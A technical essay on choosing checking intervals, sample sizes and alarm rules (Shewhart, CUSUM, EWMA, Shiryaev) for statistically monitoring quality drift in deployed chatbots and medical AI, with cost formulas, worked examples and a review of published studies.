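1/λ + (1 − γ1)sαT0 + h/P − τ + gn + T1 + T2.

The second term adds the downtime from false alarms if the operator suspends the service during each search.

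*A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of CUSUM Chart* (Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay, 2024) gives exact expressions for the two remaining quantities: s = 1/(e^(λh) − 1) and τ = 1/λ − h/(e^(λh) − 1). When drift is rare compared with checks, these are very close to s = 1/(λh), the in-control time divided by the interval, and τ = h/2, halfway between two checks.

Ahmadi-Javid and Ebadi showed that the formula fails for charts that carry information from one sample to the next. Lorenzen and Vance had believed that replacing 1/α and 1/P with the average run lengths would make it work for any chart.

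### The short form for rare drift

A commercial endpoint may change about once a year, while an operator may check it daily. Nearly all of a cycle is then in-control time, so a much simpler formula is enough. Deriving it takes four steps.

1. The cycle lasts about 1/λ hours.
2. It contains about 1/(λh) checks. Each costs a + bn and has a probability α of causing a false alarm that costs F, so checking costs (a + bn + αF)/(λh) per cycle.
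3. The drift lasts h(1/P − ½) hours before the alarm. If M = C1 − C0 is the extra harm per hour, this delay costs Mh(1/P − ½).
4. Dividing both amounts by the length of the cycle, which means multiplying by λ, gives the cost per hour:

cost rate = (a + bn + αF)/h + λMh(1/P − ½)

This leaves out the costs of repair, of harm at baseline, and of harm during scoring, diagnosis and repair. These costs don't depend on how often the operator checks, so they don't affect the best interval.

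Lengthening the interval makes the first term smaller and the second larger. Setting the derivative with respect to h to zero gives the interval with the lowest cost:

h = √[(a + bn + αF) / (λM(1/P − ½))]

At this interval the two terms are equal, so the operator spends as much on checks and false alarms as it loses to undetected drift. If an existing scheme's checks and false alarms cost far more per year than the expected harm from late detection, the operator is checking too often.

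### A worked example

Suppose a chatbot gives an unwanted kind of reply 1% of the time, and the operator wants to know if the rate rises to 2%. At each check the operator scores n = 1,000 replies and raises an alarm if 20 or more are unwanted. A drift occurs once a year on average, so λ = 1/8,760 per hour. The costs are as follows.

- **Fixed cost of a check, a = $20.** In *MLOps Monitoring at Scale for Digital Platforms* (2025), monitoring a forecasting model by hand took 60 hours of engineers' time a month, at a salary cost of $3,883. That is about $65 an hour, so $20 pays for some 18 minutes of someone's attention.
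- **Cost per reply, b = $0.05.** This is roughly the cost if a model scores every reply for half a cent and a person rereads one in 45 for $2.
- **Cost of a false alarm, F = $5,000.** At $65 an hour this covers two engineers for most of a week. Anthropic's trouble in reproducing the Claude Code faults suggests that an investigation can easily take that long.
- **Extra harm, M = $500 an hour.** Murthy and Rambabu calculate this figure as the production rate, times the cost of a defective item, times the rise in the defective share. A chatbot that sends 10,000 replies an hour gives 100 more bad ones after the drift. At $5 each, they cost $500.

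The $5 is the hardest of these numbers to defend, because a bad reply has no price list as a spoiled casting does.

The chance of 20 or more bad replies in 1,000 is α = 0.0033 when the true rate is 1% and P = 0.53 when it is 2%. A check therefore costs $20 + $50 + 0.0033 × $5,000 = $86.44, where the last $16.44 is the expected cost of a false alarm. The delay factor 1/P − ½ is 1.38. The best interval is

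h = √[86.44 / ((1/8,760) × 500 × 1.38)] ≈ 33 hours.

The operator makes about 265 checks a year and gets a false alarm about every 14 months. Drift lasts an average of 46 hours before the alarm. Over a year, scoring costs $18,500, false alarms cost $4,400 and undetected drift costs $22,900, for a total of $45,800. A daily check would cost about $48,200 a year, which may be worth paying for a simpler routine. A weekly check would cost $120,800, almost all of it from undetected drift.

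The full formula gives nearly the same answer. If diagnosis and repair take 24 hours and cost $10,000, and the service stays online throughout, the best interval is 33.4 hours instead of 33.1. Diagnosis and repair add about $22,000 a year, including the harm done while engineers work, but checking more often can't reduce that amount.

*Trade-Off Analysis vs. Constrained Optimization with an Economic Control Chart Model* (Simpson and Keats, 1994) adapts a foundry example from Lorenzen and Vance in which the process drifts every 33 hours on average, or more than 260 times a year, and loses an extra $835 for each hour out of control. Sampling intervals copied from factory practice would be far too short for a model that drifts once a year at a similar hourly loss.

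### The square-root rule

Both λ and M are under the square root, so the best interval changes more slowly than they do. Quadrupling either the harm per hour or the drift rate halves the interval, and making the harm a hundred times greater cuts it to a tenth. The table shows the effect of changing one input of the example at a time. For the other sample sizes, it uses the alarm limit with the lowest cost.

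| Case | Alarm at | Best interval | Mean delay | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 20 | 33 hours | 46 hours | $45,800 |
| M = $125 an hour | 20 | 66 hours | 92 hours | $22,900 |
| M = $2,000 an hour | 20 | 17 hours | 23 hours | $91,600 |
| λ = 0.4 a year | 20 | 52 hours | 72 hours | $29,000 |
| λ = 2.4 a year | 20 | 21 hours | 30 hours | $70,900 |
| n = 500 | 12 | 21 hours | 59 hours | $59,100 |
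| n = 2,000 | 33 | 63 hours | 40 hours | $39,600 |
| n = 4,000 | 62 | 87 hours | 45 hours | $44,900 |

The two drift rates, both based on counts by Chauvin and colleagues, are the upper bound for OpenAI's endpoints and the rate for inexpensive endpoints. All else being equal, a customer of a low-cost host should therefore check more than twice as often as a customer of a large developer.

The best checking interval also depends heavily on whose losses the company counts. Suppose it bears only $100 of the $500 in hourly harm, as refunds and lost customers, while users bear the rest. To minimize its own losses, the company would check every 74 hours. The average drift would then last over four days, which is far too long given the losses to users.

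Cheaper checks also shorten the best interval, but not to zero. If scoring were free, false alarms would be the only cost left in the first term, and the best interval for 1,000 replies would be about 14 hours. This result depends on the alarm rule. On a chart that judges each sample separately, every additional check is another chance for a false alarm. *The Bayesian process control with multiple assignable causes* (2012) uses a scheme that combines all the samples into one running estimate of the system's state. An extra sample then only adds information, so the best interval shrinks toward zero when sampling is free.

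The same study also considers not running the process at all, an option the short formula leaves out. The expected harm before the next sample exceeds the income from running if the interval is too long, and the cost of sampling exceeds that income if the interval is too short. For a chatbot feature with a small profit and a costly failure, there might be no interval that makes it worth running, and the operator should then leave it switched off.

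### Larger samples or more frequent ones

The same budget can pay for small, frequent samples or large, infrequent ones. In *On the Most Economical Sample Size for Controlling the Mean*, Weiler (1952) derived a formula for the sample size that detects a given change with the least inspection. That sample size doesn't necessarily minimize total cost, because each check also has a fixed cost and can raise a false alarm.

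Substituting the best interval into the short form gives the lowest cost rate that a sample size and alarm limit can achieve:

lowest cost rate = 2√[λM × (a + bn + αF) × (1/P − ½)]

The harm and the drift rate appear only in the factor λM, which is the same for every sample size and limit. The operator can therefore choose n and the limit first, by minimizing (a + bn + αF) × (1/P − ½), and then calculate the interval. Murthy and Rambabu found the same pattern in one of their foundries with a fuller model. When they raised the drift rate, the best interval became shorter, but the best sample size and control limits stayed the same.

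In the worked example, the operator should take larger samples less often. Doubling the sample to 2,000 replies and raising the limit to 33 increases the power from 0.53 to 0.89. The operator then needs to check only every 63 hours, yet the mean delay falls from 46 hours to 40 and the yearly cost falls by $6,200. Doubling again to 4,000 replies is worse. The power can rise only from 0.89 to 0.98, which reduces the average number of checks before an alarm from 1.13 to 1.02, but each check costs another $100 to score. Below 1,000 replies, the results worsen quickly. With 500 replies, the power is 0.30, and the average drift runs for 59 hours even with checks every 21 hours.

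An operator whose chart misses a large share of drifts at the first check should usually enlarge the sample. If the chart already catches nine in ten at that check, only more frequent checks will shorten the delay much further. The best sample size also rises with the fixed cost per check and falls with the cost per reply. The choice of alarm limit matters less here. With 1,000 replies, setting the limit at 19 instead of 20 saves only about $660 a year.

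The size of the drift has the strongest influence on the sample size. Khanday and Singh (2016), in *Economic Design of X Control Chart under DEWMA Model*, used Duncan's cost function to calculate designs for a chart with limits at three standard deviations. The best design for catching a shift of one standard deviation of a single measurement was to sample 23 items every 2.3 hours. For a shift twice as large, it was to sample six items every 1.6 hours. Detecting a drift half as large requires about four times the sample, as it does with judged probes.

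### Where the assumptions fail

Deeb and Hryniewicz (2004), in *An approximate optimal economic inspection interval*, state the assumptions behind such models with unusual clarity. They assume that the process shifts by a known amount, that the shift happens at random with a constant rate, and that the process then stays out of control until someone corrects it. They also assume that only an inspection can reveal the state of the process, and their cost formula assumes that harm accumulates in proportion to time. Deployed AI systems violate each of these assumptions to some degree.

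**The size of the drift is rarely known.** In the worked example, the operator designed the chart to detect a rise to 2%. If the rate rises only to 1.5%, the power drops to 0.12 and the mean delay grows from 46 hours to over 240. The smaller drift does half as much harm per hour ($250), but it costs about $63,000 before the alarm, nearly three times as much as a rise to 2%. A rise to 4% does $1,500 of harm per hour, but it costs only about $25,000 because the chart almost always catches it at the next check.

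Murthy and Rambabu report that several authors, including Duncan, compared models that had many causes of drift to a model that had one average cause, and found that the simpler model gave similar results. Relying on one average cause seems less safe for AI systems, where a fault may affect 2% of requests or all of them. An operator can instead list several plausible drifts, estimate how likely each is, and replace M(1/P − ½) in the formula with its weighted average. If rises to 1.5%, 2% and 4% are equally likely, the best interval in the example falls from 33 hours to 26, and more than half of the expected loss comes from the smallest drift. *Economic Design of Fraction Defective Control Charts* presents a cost model with several out-of-control states for charts that count defective items, which are the closest factory equivalent of a chart of bad replies. Later work covered shifts of random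 size. *Control charts* (2004) applied a cost-based method to data from a Portuguese pulp and paper plant and found that it could cut costs substantially compared with conventional procedures.

**The drift rate is not constant.** Assuming a constant rate means treating drift as equally likely in any hour, however long the system has been stable. *A unified approach to the economic aspects of statistical quality control* calls this assumption potentially critical. But Simpson and Keats cite a study in which McWilliams replaced the constant rate with rates that change as the process ages, and found virtually no effect on the best design or its cost.

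McWilliams' result probably covers an AI model whose environment changes gradually. It doesn't cover drift that arrives with software releases, when the risk is concentrated in a few hours that the developer knows in advance. Murthy and Rambabu recommend separating predictable changes, such as tool wear, from random ones before applying the cost model. A developer can do the same by testing every release as it goes out and using λ only for changes it doesn't know about. A customer who rents the AI model usually isn't warned about releases, so a constant rate is a reasonable description of the drift they face.

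**Some drifts end before anyone detects them.** Checking every 33 hours with a power of 0.53, as in the worked example, would catch a 16-hour fault like Grok's only about a quarter of the time. The formula also overstates how much harm checking can prevent for such short faults, because it counts harm as continuing until the alarm. If most faults are this short, the operator has to check every few hours, or accept that monitoring will miss many of them and put effort into preventing them.

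A model's finite life has a similar effect, since a drift does no more harm once the operator retires the model. Deeb and Hryniewicz calculated the best interval for production runs of limited length. In their examples, the best interval was only about 5% shorter for a run of ten average in-control periods than for a run of 500. A model that drifts once a year may be replaced after a single such period, which is much shorter than the runs in their examples.

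**Users notice drift too.** In the formula, every detection comes from a scheduled check, but user complaints exposed most of the known incidents. The scheme in the worked example costs $45,800 a year, which equals the harm from about 92 hours of drift. If users would report the problem within that time, and the operator would act on their reports, the scheme would cost more than it saved. Complaints about GPT-4o's flattery made the problem clear in about three days. The Claude bugs of August 2025 took weeks to isolate, so the same scheme would have paid for itself several times over at the example's rate of harm. Scheduled checks are therefore most valuable for behaviors that users can't see or don't mind, such as subtly wrong medical advice or agreeable answers they like.

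**An alarm does not always lead to a diagnosis.** In the model, every investigation reaches the right conclusion. In practice, engineers who can't reproduce a real fault may dismiss a true alarm as a false one, and the drift continues until another check raises an alarm. If they dismiss one true alarm in three, the effective power in the worked example falls from 0.53 to 0.35. Spending more on each investigation can then be a better use of money than checking more often.

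**Harm can accumulate unevenly over time.** A factory that produces 150 castings an hour day and night loses the same amount in each hour of drift, but the harm from a drifting chatbot rises and falls with its traffic. The operator can adjust for this by measuring the interval in replies instead of hours. At an average of 10,000 replies an hour, 33 hours becomes one check every 330,000 replies, which puts more checks in busy periods. Counting replies doesn't help with harm that comes in single catastrophic events, for which an hourly average means little. Harm can also grow faster than the number of bad replies, for instance if users lose trust in a service only after weeks of poor answers. A constant M then understates the harm from long delays, and the operator should check more often than the formula suggests.

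## Choosing the alarm rule: Shewhart, CUSUM and EWMA

The chart in the worked example is slow to detect a rise from 1% to 1.5% because each check uses only the current sample, even if many earlier ones were suspicious. Two other rules also use earlier samples. E. S. Page of the University of Cambridge published the cumulative sum chart (CUSUM) in 1954, and S. W. Roberts published the exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart in 1959. Both use the same scores as a Shewhart chart, so changing the rule requires no extra scoring.

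### The three rules on one series

Suppose a judge flags 10% of an assistant's replies at baseline, and the operator scores 100 replies a day. The expected daily count is 10 flags, with a standard deviation of 3. Let x be the count at the latest check.

- The Shewhart rule raises an alarm if x exceeds 10 + 3.07 × 3 = 19.2, which means at 20 flags or more.
- The CUSUM rule keeps a running sum S, which starts at zero. At each check, new S = max(0, old S + x − 10 − k), and the alarm sounds when S exceeds H. Here the reference value k is 1.5 flags (half a standard deviation) and the decision limit H is 15 flags (five standard deviations).
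- The EWMA rule keeps a weighted average Z, which starts at the baseline of 10. At each check, new Z = r × x + (1 − r) × old Z. The standard deviation of Z settles at 3 × √(r/(2 − r)), which is exactly 1 for a weight r of 0.2. A limit 2.938 standard deviations above the baseline puts the alarm at 12.94.

If the counts follow a normal distribution and each chart signals both rises and falls, all three settings give one false alarm in about 465 checks. An operator who cares only about rises can drop the lower half of the chart, which halves the false alarms.

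In the invented series below, the true rate rises from 10% to 13% after check 6. This is a shift of one standard deviation.

| Check | Flags in 100 replies | CUSUM (alarm above 15) | EWMA (alarm above 12.94) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0 | 9.80 |
| 2 | 12 | 0.5 | 10.24 |
| 3 | 8 | 0 | 9.79 |
| 4 | 11 | 0 | 10.03 |
| 5 | 7 | 0 | 9.43 |
| 6 | 10 | 0 | 9.54 |
| 7 | 14 | 2.5 | 10.43 |
| 8 | 11 | 2.0 | 10.55 |
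| 9 | 15 | 5.5 | 11.44 |
| 10 | 12 | 6.0 | 11.55 |
| 11 | 16 | 10.5 | 12.44 |
| 12 | 13 | 12.0 | 12.55 |
| 13 | 10 | 10.5 | 12.04 |
| 14 | 17 | 16.0 (alarm) | 13.03 (alarm) |

The Shewhart chart never raises an alarm, because the highest count is 17. CUSUM and EWMA both raise one at check 14, the eighth after the drift began. None of the eight counts is unusual alone, but eight in a row averaging 13.5 would be very unlikely at a true rate of 10%.

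CUSUM also gives a rough date and size for the drift. The sum was last zero at check 6, so the change probably came just after that, and the operator can search the release log for that day. For the size, the textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* adds k and S/N to the baseline, where N is the number of checks since the sum left zero. Here the estimate is 10 + 1.5 + 16/8 = 13.5 flags. Such estimates tend to be a little high, because an alarm is more likely just after chance has raised the counts.

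### The log-likelihood ratio behind CUSUM

Page's rule looks like a bookkeeping trick, but it follows from a general way of weighing evidence. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, derive it along these lines:

1. Write down the probability of each possible observation at baseline, f0(x), and after the drift that the chart should catch, f1(x).
2. For each observation, compute the log-likelihood ratio ln(f1(x)/f0(x)). It is positive if the observation is more probable after the drift than before it.
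3. Add up these values. The total falls on average while the system is in control and rises on average afterwards, so it is lowest at about the time the drift begins.
4. Measure how far the total has climbed above its lowest point so far, and raise an alarm when the climb reaches H.

The height above the lowest point, W, is never negative, and the operator can update it without storing past observations: new W = max(0, old W + ln(f1(x)/f0(x))). Measuring from the lowest point is the same as choosing the starting date that best fits the hypothesis of a drift.

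In the worked example, each observation is one reply, and the operator wants to detect a rise in bad replies from 1% to 2%. A bad reply adds ln(0.02/0.01), or about 0.693, to the sum. An acceptable reply adds ln(0.98/0.99), or about −0.010. About 68 acceptable replies cancel one bad reply, so the sum rises on average only if more than about one reply in 69 (1.44%) is bad. Statisticians call this version a Bernoulli CUSUM. It doesn't rely on a normal approximation, which is poor for rare failures, and it still works if the number of scored replies varies from check to check.

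If scores are normally distributed and x is a score's distance from the baseline in standard deviations, the log-likelihood ratio for a shift of size δ is δ × (x − δ/2). Dividing by δ gives x − δ/2, which is the rule used in the series above with k = δ/2.

### Setting k, H, r and the limits

The derivation sets k at half the shift that the operator wants to detect, and H then sets the false-alarm rate. With k at half a standard deviation, an H of about 4 standard deviations gives an ARL0 of 170 (Knoth, Woodall and colleagues, 2021, *A Critique of a Variety of "Memory-Based" Process Monitoring Methods*), and an H of 5 gives 465. Raising H from 4 to 5 therefore makes false alarms almost three times rarer. It delays the detection of a one-standard-deviation shift by only about two checks, because the sum climbs half a standard deviation per check after such a shift.

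For the log-likelihood version, setting H to the natural logarithm of the desired ARL0 makes false alarms at least as rare as required, but it is far too cautious when failures are rare. The Shewhart chart in the worked example has an ARL0 of about 300 checks, or 304,000 scored replies, whose logarithm is 12.6. With H at 12.6, false alarms would be about 400 times rarer than intended, and the CUSUM would need about 2,900 replies to detect a doubling of the failure rate. An H of 6.63 gives the intended false-alarm rate and detects the doubling in about 1,400 replies. Operators should therefore find H by simulation. They can generate replies at the baseline rate, run the rule on them many times, and adjust H until false alarms are as rare as they want.

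For EWMA, the weight r plays the part of k. A small r averages over many checks and suits small shifts, while an r of 1 ignores the past and turns the chart into a Shewhart chart. Lucas and Saccucci (1990), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes*, calculated the settings that detect a given shift fastest. For an ARL0 of 500, they are:

| Shift to detect (standard deviations) | Best weight r | Limit (standard deviations of Z) | Mean checks to alarm |
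|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 2.62 | 28.7 |
| 1 | 0.12 to 0.15 | 2.86 to 2.91 | 10.2 |
| 2 | 0.36 to 0.37 | 3.04 to 3.05 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 0.66 to 0.70 | 3.08 to 3.09 | 1.9 |

All these settings assume that the operator knows the baseline exactly. If the operator estimates it from a limited number of checks, the true false-alarm rate can be much higher than the designed one. In a textbook chapter example that used 100 observations to estimate the baseline, the EWMA limit had to widen from 2.938 to 3.384 standard deviations to give a 90% chance that ARL0 would reach 465.

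A CUSUM should be more sensitive just after a repair, because the repair may not have worked. Lucas and Crosier proposed restarting it at H/2 instead of zero. With k at 0.5 and H at 5, this head start cuts the average time to detect a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 checks to 6.4, if the shift is present from the restart. ARL0 falls only from 465 to 430. An operator who has just rolled back a model could use the same head start to find out quickly whether the rollback fixed the problem.

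### Run lengths at the same false-alarm rate

Rules can be compared fairly only if they have the same ARL0, so every rule in the next table has an ARL0 of 465 checks. The EWMA and CUSUM figures come from Lucas and Saccucci and from *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*. The Shewhart figures follow from the normal distribution with limits at 3.07 standard deviations.

| Shift (standard deviations) | Shewhart | CUSUM, k = 0.5, H = 5 | EWMA, r = 0.2 | EWMA, r = 0.133 |
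|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 189 | 38 | 40 | 33 |
| 1 | 52 | 10.4 | 10.4 | 10.1 |
| 2 | 7.0 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.1 |

CUSUM and EWMA use past observations as well as the latest one, so they detect shifts of half to one standard deviation about five times faster than a Shewhart chart. They are somewhat slower for shifts of three or more standard deviations. The choice between CUSUM and EWMA matters much less. Lucas and Saccucci compared them over a wide range of settings and found so little practical difference that they recommend using whichever an organization already has.

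The size of a drift in standard deviations depends on the sample size. A rise from 1% to 2% is a shift of one standard deviation in a sample of 100 replies but 3.2 in a sample of 1,000. Lucas and Saccucci conclude that an engineer who can choose the sample size freely has little need for anything but a Shewhart chart, since a large enough sample makes any given shift large in standard deviations. The cost model in the worked example already produced such a sample size.

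This conclusion holds only for the drift that the sample was sized for. The table below gives the average delay in the worked example, where the operator scores 1,000 replies every 33 hours. Each CUSUM processes the replies one by one, and its H is set to match the false-alarm rate of the Shewhart chart (6.63 for the CUSUM tuned to 2%, 5.56 for the one tuned to 1.5%). The CUSUM delays are approximate and assume that the drift begins after a long stable period.

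| True rate after drift | Shewhart, alarm at 20 | CUSUM tuned to 2% | CUSUM tuned to 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 250 hours | 165 hours | 130 hours |
| 2% | 46 hours | 46 hours | 50 hours |
| 4% | 17 hours | 17 hours | 17 hours |

At 2%, the CUSUM tuned to that rate has no advantage over the Shewhart chart. At 1.5%, the CUSUM tuned to the smaller drift cuts the delay almost in half, and the harm before the alarm falls from about $63,000 to $32,000. However, its alarm comes about four hours later if the rate doubles. An operator who doesn't know how large the drift will be should therefore tune the CUSUM to the smallest drift worth investigating rather than the most likely one.

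Larger samples also can't replace a rule's memory of earlier days when scores vary from day to day for reasons other than sampling error. Lucas and Saccucci describe chemical processes in which only part of the variance of a sample average shrinks as the sample grows. The same is true of a chatbot's average score when its share of medical questions changes daily. Scoring ten times as many replies on one day measures that day more precisely but doesn't show how unusual the day was. That requires data from more days, which CUSUM and EWMA combine.

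### Sudden jumps and slow starts

CUSUM can be slow to react to a very large jump because the sum has to reach H before it raises an alarm. With k at 0.5, H at 5 and the sum at zero, a single count has to lie 5.5 standard deviations above the baseline to raise one. In 1982 Lucas proposed running a Shewhart chart alongside the CUSUM and acting on an alarm from either. For a Shewhart chart paired with EWMA, Lucas and Saccucci recommend limits of 4 to 4.5 standard deviations, wider than usual, to avoid adding many false alarms.

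Adding a limit at 4 standard deviations to the CUSUM in the table reduces the average time to detect a shift of that size from 2.0 checks to 1.6. ARL0 falls from 465 to roughly 450, so false alarms become only slightly more frequent. The gain is modest, but a drift this large does the most harm per hour.

EWMA has a weakness that the averages in the table conceal. They assume that Z stands at the baseline when the drift begins. Suppose one update makes an assistant less flattering for a few weeks, and the next makes it more flattering than ever. Z then starts below the baseline and has to climb back before it can approach the upper limit. CUSUM can't fall behind in this way, because the sum never goes below zero. Lucas and Saccucci calculated the delay for the worst case, in which Z is close to the opposite limit:

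| Shift (standard deviations) | EWMA from the baseline, r = 0.133 | EWMA, worst case | CUSUM, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33.3 | 34.2 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 10.1 | 13.3 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 4.2 | 2.6 |

They consider the extreme case highly unlikely and suggest Shewhart limits to guard against it. An operator who watches only for rises can also reset Z to the baseline whenever Z falls below it.

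A plain average of all scores since launch gives old scores even more weight, so it makes a poor alarm. After 200 days at 10 flags and 20 days at 13, the average is still only 10.3. Knoth and colleagues report that charts of this kind detect changes well at the very start of monitoring but detect later ones poorly. They make a similar criticism of the many published charts that feed one rule's output into another, such as an EWMA into a CUSUM. Most of the studies that favor these charts assume that the change happens as monitoring begins, or compare the new chart with a badly tuned alternative. When Knoth and colleagues compared one such hybrid with a plain CUSUM whose k suited the shift, the CUSUM did about as well or better. They do not object to running two charts side by side, as Lucas proposed.

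### What the optimality theorems prove

CUSUM has stronger theoretical support than its rivals, but the theorems cover only worst-case detection delay. In 1971 Gary Lorden considered all alarm rules that keep the average time to a false alarm above a chosen level. For each rule, he took the expected delay given the worst possible starting time for the drift and the worst possible observations before it. He proved that CUSUM's worst-case delay approaches the smallest achievable as false alarms become rarer. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that CUSUM achieves the smallest worst-case delay exactly, for any false-alarm rate.

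The proofs assume that the observations are independent and that the designer knows their distribution before and after the change. A CUSUM tuned to a rise from 1% to 2% is therefore optimal for a rise to exactly 2%. If the rate rises to 1.5%, a CUSUM tuned to 1.5% detects it sooner, as in the worked example. Replies from one conversation aren't independent, so they need other methods. The theorems also take the stream of observations as given, so they don't cover how often to check, how many replies to score, or rules that save money by skipping observations.

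*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) reports that the smallest achievable delay approaches ln(ARL0)/D as false alarms become rarer. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average amount that each observation adds to the sum after the drift. In the worked example D is 0.0039 per reply, so the formula gives a delay of about 3,200 replies. The CUSUM's actual worst-case delay is about 1,500, so the formula is a poor forecast at realistic false-alarm rates. It is more useful for showing how false alarms trade off against delay. The delay grows only with the logarithm of ARL0, so an operator can make false alarms much rarer with a moderate increase in delay.

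The best rule depends on the criterion. Lorden's worst case is pessimistic, since the observations just before a drift are rarely the least favorable ones. Moshe Pollak proposed taking the worst case only over when the drift starts. Under that criterion, a close relative of CUSUM called the Shiryaev-Roberts rule comes within a constant of the best possible delay as false alarms become rare. For a given false-alarm rate, the Shewhart chart has the highest probability of detecting a change at the first observation after it happens. That is the relevant measure if nearly all the harm comes before a second check could take place.

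Albert Shiryaev's version of the problem is Bayesian, which means that it starts from a probability for when the drift will begin. It assumes that a drift is equally likely to start in each interval between checks, with probability ρ. After each check, the operator updates the probability p that a drift has already begun:

1. Allow for a drift since the last check: p′ = p + (1 − p) × ρ.
2. Compute the likelihood ratio L of the new sample, which is its probability after the drift divided by its probability at baseline.
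3. Update: new p = p′L / (p′L + 1 − p′).

The alarm sounds when p passes a threshold. Shiryaev proved that this rule minimizes the average delay for a given probability that the alarm is false. A threshold of 95%, for example, keeps that probability at or below 5%. Like Lorden's proof, Shiryaev's assumes known distributions and independent observations, but it also assumes a correct value of ρ.

In the worked example, ρ is about 0.4%, given one drift a year and a check every 33 hours. A sample with 20 bad replies, just enough for a Shewhart alarm, is 50 times as probable at a rate of 2% as at 1%. After a long quiet period, one such sample raises p to only about 16%, because drift is rare. A second raises it to 91%. Engineers might find p easier to act on than a sum that has passed 6.63, because they can use it to judge how seriously to take an alarm.

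The operator does not need a precise estimate of the drift rate ρ. Doubling ρ roughly doubles the odds of a drift, and so does one more bad reply, so an estimate that is wrong by a factor of two changes the odds about as much as a single bad reply. The operator can also raise ρ for the first check after a known release, when drift is more likely.

Veeravalli and Banerjee simulated Shiryaev's rule for a shift of one standard deviation, with ρ at 1%. Reducing the probability of a false alarm from 12% to 0.56% doubled the average detection delay from 6.9 observations to 13.9. Reducing that probability another tenfold added only 4.7 observations to the delay.

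### CUSUM on medical AI

Most published tests of CUSUM on AI systems come from medicine. In a 2024 conference paper, *Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models by detecting change-points*, Prathapan, Samala and colleagues from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and several universities tested it on a program that looks for breast cancer in mammograms. They used 12,800 exams of women without cancer and tracked the program's specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. Cancers were too rare in the data to track how many the program caught.

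Each experiment ran for 120 simulated days with 100 exams a day. From day 61 the researchers applied a filter that removes noise from the images, as a clinic might after changing its software. The filter raised specificity from 83.7% to 87.6%, about 1.6 times its daily standard deviation. A higher specificity sounds like good news, but it can also mean that the program has become less ready to report cancer. They repeated the experiment 1,000 times with different random exams, using a CUSUM that watched for both rises and falls. In the table, k and H are in standard deviations:

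| k | H | Average delay | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 3.1 days | 285 days |
| 0.5 | 5 | 4.1 days | 990 days |
| 1 | 4 | 7.1 days | 14,979 days |
| 1 | 5 | 8.9 days | No false alarms |

The delays are a little shorter than theory predicts. The times between false alarms are much less certain, because each experiment had only 60 days before the change. The researchers divided the total days observed by the number of false alarms, so the figure of 14,979 days comes from about four false alarms across all 1,000 experiments. The figure of 285 days also looks optimistic, since almost the same settings give a false alarm every 170 checks for independent, normally distributed scores.

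In a separate simulation, Prathapan and colleagues lowered a performance score from 0.86 to 0.83, with a daily standard deviation of 0.05. This is a shift of 0.6 standard deviations, for which k should be 0.3. With k at 0.6 and H at 4, the average delay was 26.5 days, with a false alarm about every 404 days. With k at 1, the delay grew to 184 days. When k is larger than the shift, the sum falls on average even after the drift, so the alarm goes off only after an unusual run of bad days.

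Many of the same researchers followed this up in a journal article, *Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis Using CUSUM Chart* (Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, 2026). They tracked the share of exams that the program calls negative, which a clinic can measure without knowing who has cancer. When that share shifted by 1.5 standard deviations, CUSUM detected the change within 5 days on average, with 293 days between false alarms. They also found that a CUSUM tuned to small shifts can tolerate scores that aren't normally distributed. A chatbot operator could chart its refusal rate in the same way, without paying for careful judgments of every answer, though an alarm wouldn't show whether the change was harmful.

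In all these experiments the researchers introduced the drift themselves, as a sudden and lasting change on a known day. The results therefore confirm that run-length calculations hold for the scores of a real AI program, but they don't show how CUSUM performs when drift is gradual or when a clinic's patients change with the seasons. For clinics that want to try CUSUM, Prathapan has presented an FDA tool called AIM-CU. Given an acceptable false-alarm rate, it proposes CUSUM settings and estimates how long it would take to detect a drift of a given size.

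## Setting the design when the cost figures are rough

The worked example used a cost of $5 per bad reply. Nobody knows such a figure to within a factor of two, but an operator can put a range on it. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, separates the probability of a failure, the probability that the failure harms someone despite the safeguards, and the severity of that harm. If 2.5% to 10% of bad replies harm someone, and the average loss when they do is $50 to $200, a bad reply costs $1.25 to $20 on average. The 100 extra bad replies an hour after a drift then cost $125 to $2,000, or between a quarter of the worked example's $500 and four times that figure.

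Some ranges are much wider. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives a range spanning several orders of magnitude for the economic severity of copyright violations. Other harms have no accepted price. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) reports that the European Commission concluded it could not quantify the Act's impact on fundamental rights, at least not in money.

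### What a wrong estimate costs

Let U be the cost of one check including its expected false alarms, a + bn + αF, and let V be λM(1/P − ½), the cost of late detection per hour of interval. The short formula becomes

cost rate = U/h + Vh.

At the best interval, √(U/V), each term equals √(UV), so the lowest cost is 2√(UV). If the operator instead uses x times the best interval, the terms become √(UV)/x and x√(UV). Dividing their sum by the lowest cost gives

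cost / lowest cost = ½(x + 1/x).

The best interval depends on the square root of M, so an estimate of M that is wrong by a factor of four makes the interval wrong by a factor of two. The cost is then ½(2 + ½) = 1.25 times the minimum, whether the estimate was too high or too low.

| Error in the estimate of M | Error in the interval | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 6% |
| 4 times | 2 times | 25% |
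| 10 times | 3.2 times | 74% |
| 100 times | 10 times | 405% |

Errors in the drift rate λ have the same effect as errors in M, and the two multiply. If the operator underestimates M by a factor of 4 and λ by a factor of 2.5, the combined error is tenfold. If one estimate is too low and the other too high by these same factors, the errors nearly cancel and the extra cost is 3%.

The square-root rule also works well in fuller models. Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay doubled the hourly cost of an out-of-control process from $100 to $200 while the in-control cost stayed at $10. Their best sampling interval fell from 0.36 hours to 0.24, close to the 0.25 that the rule predicts.

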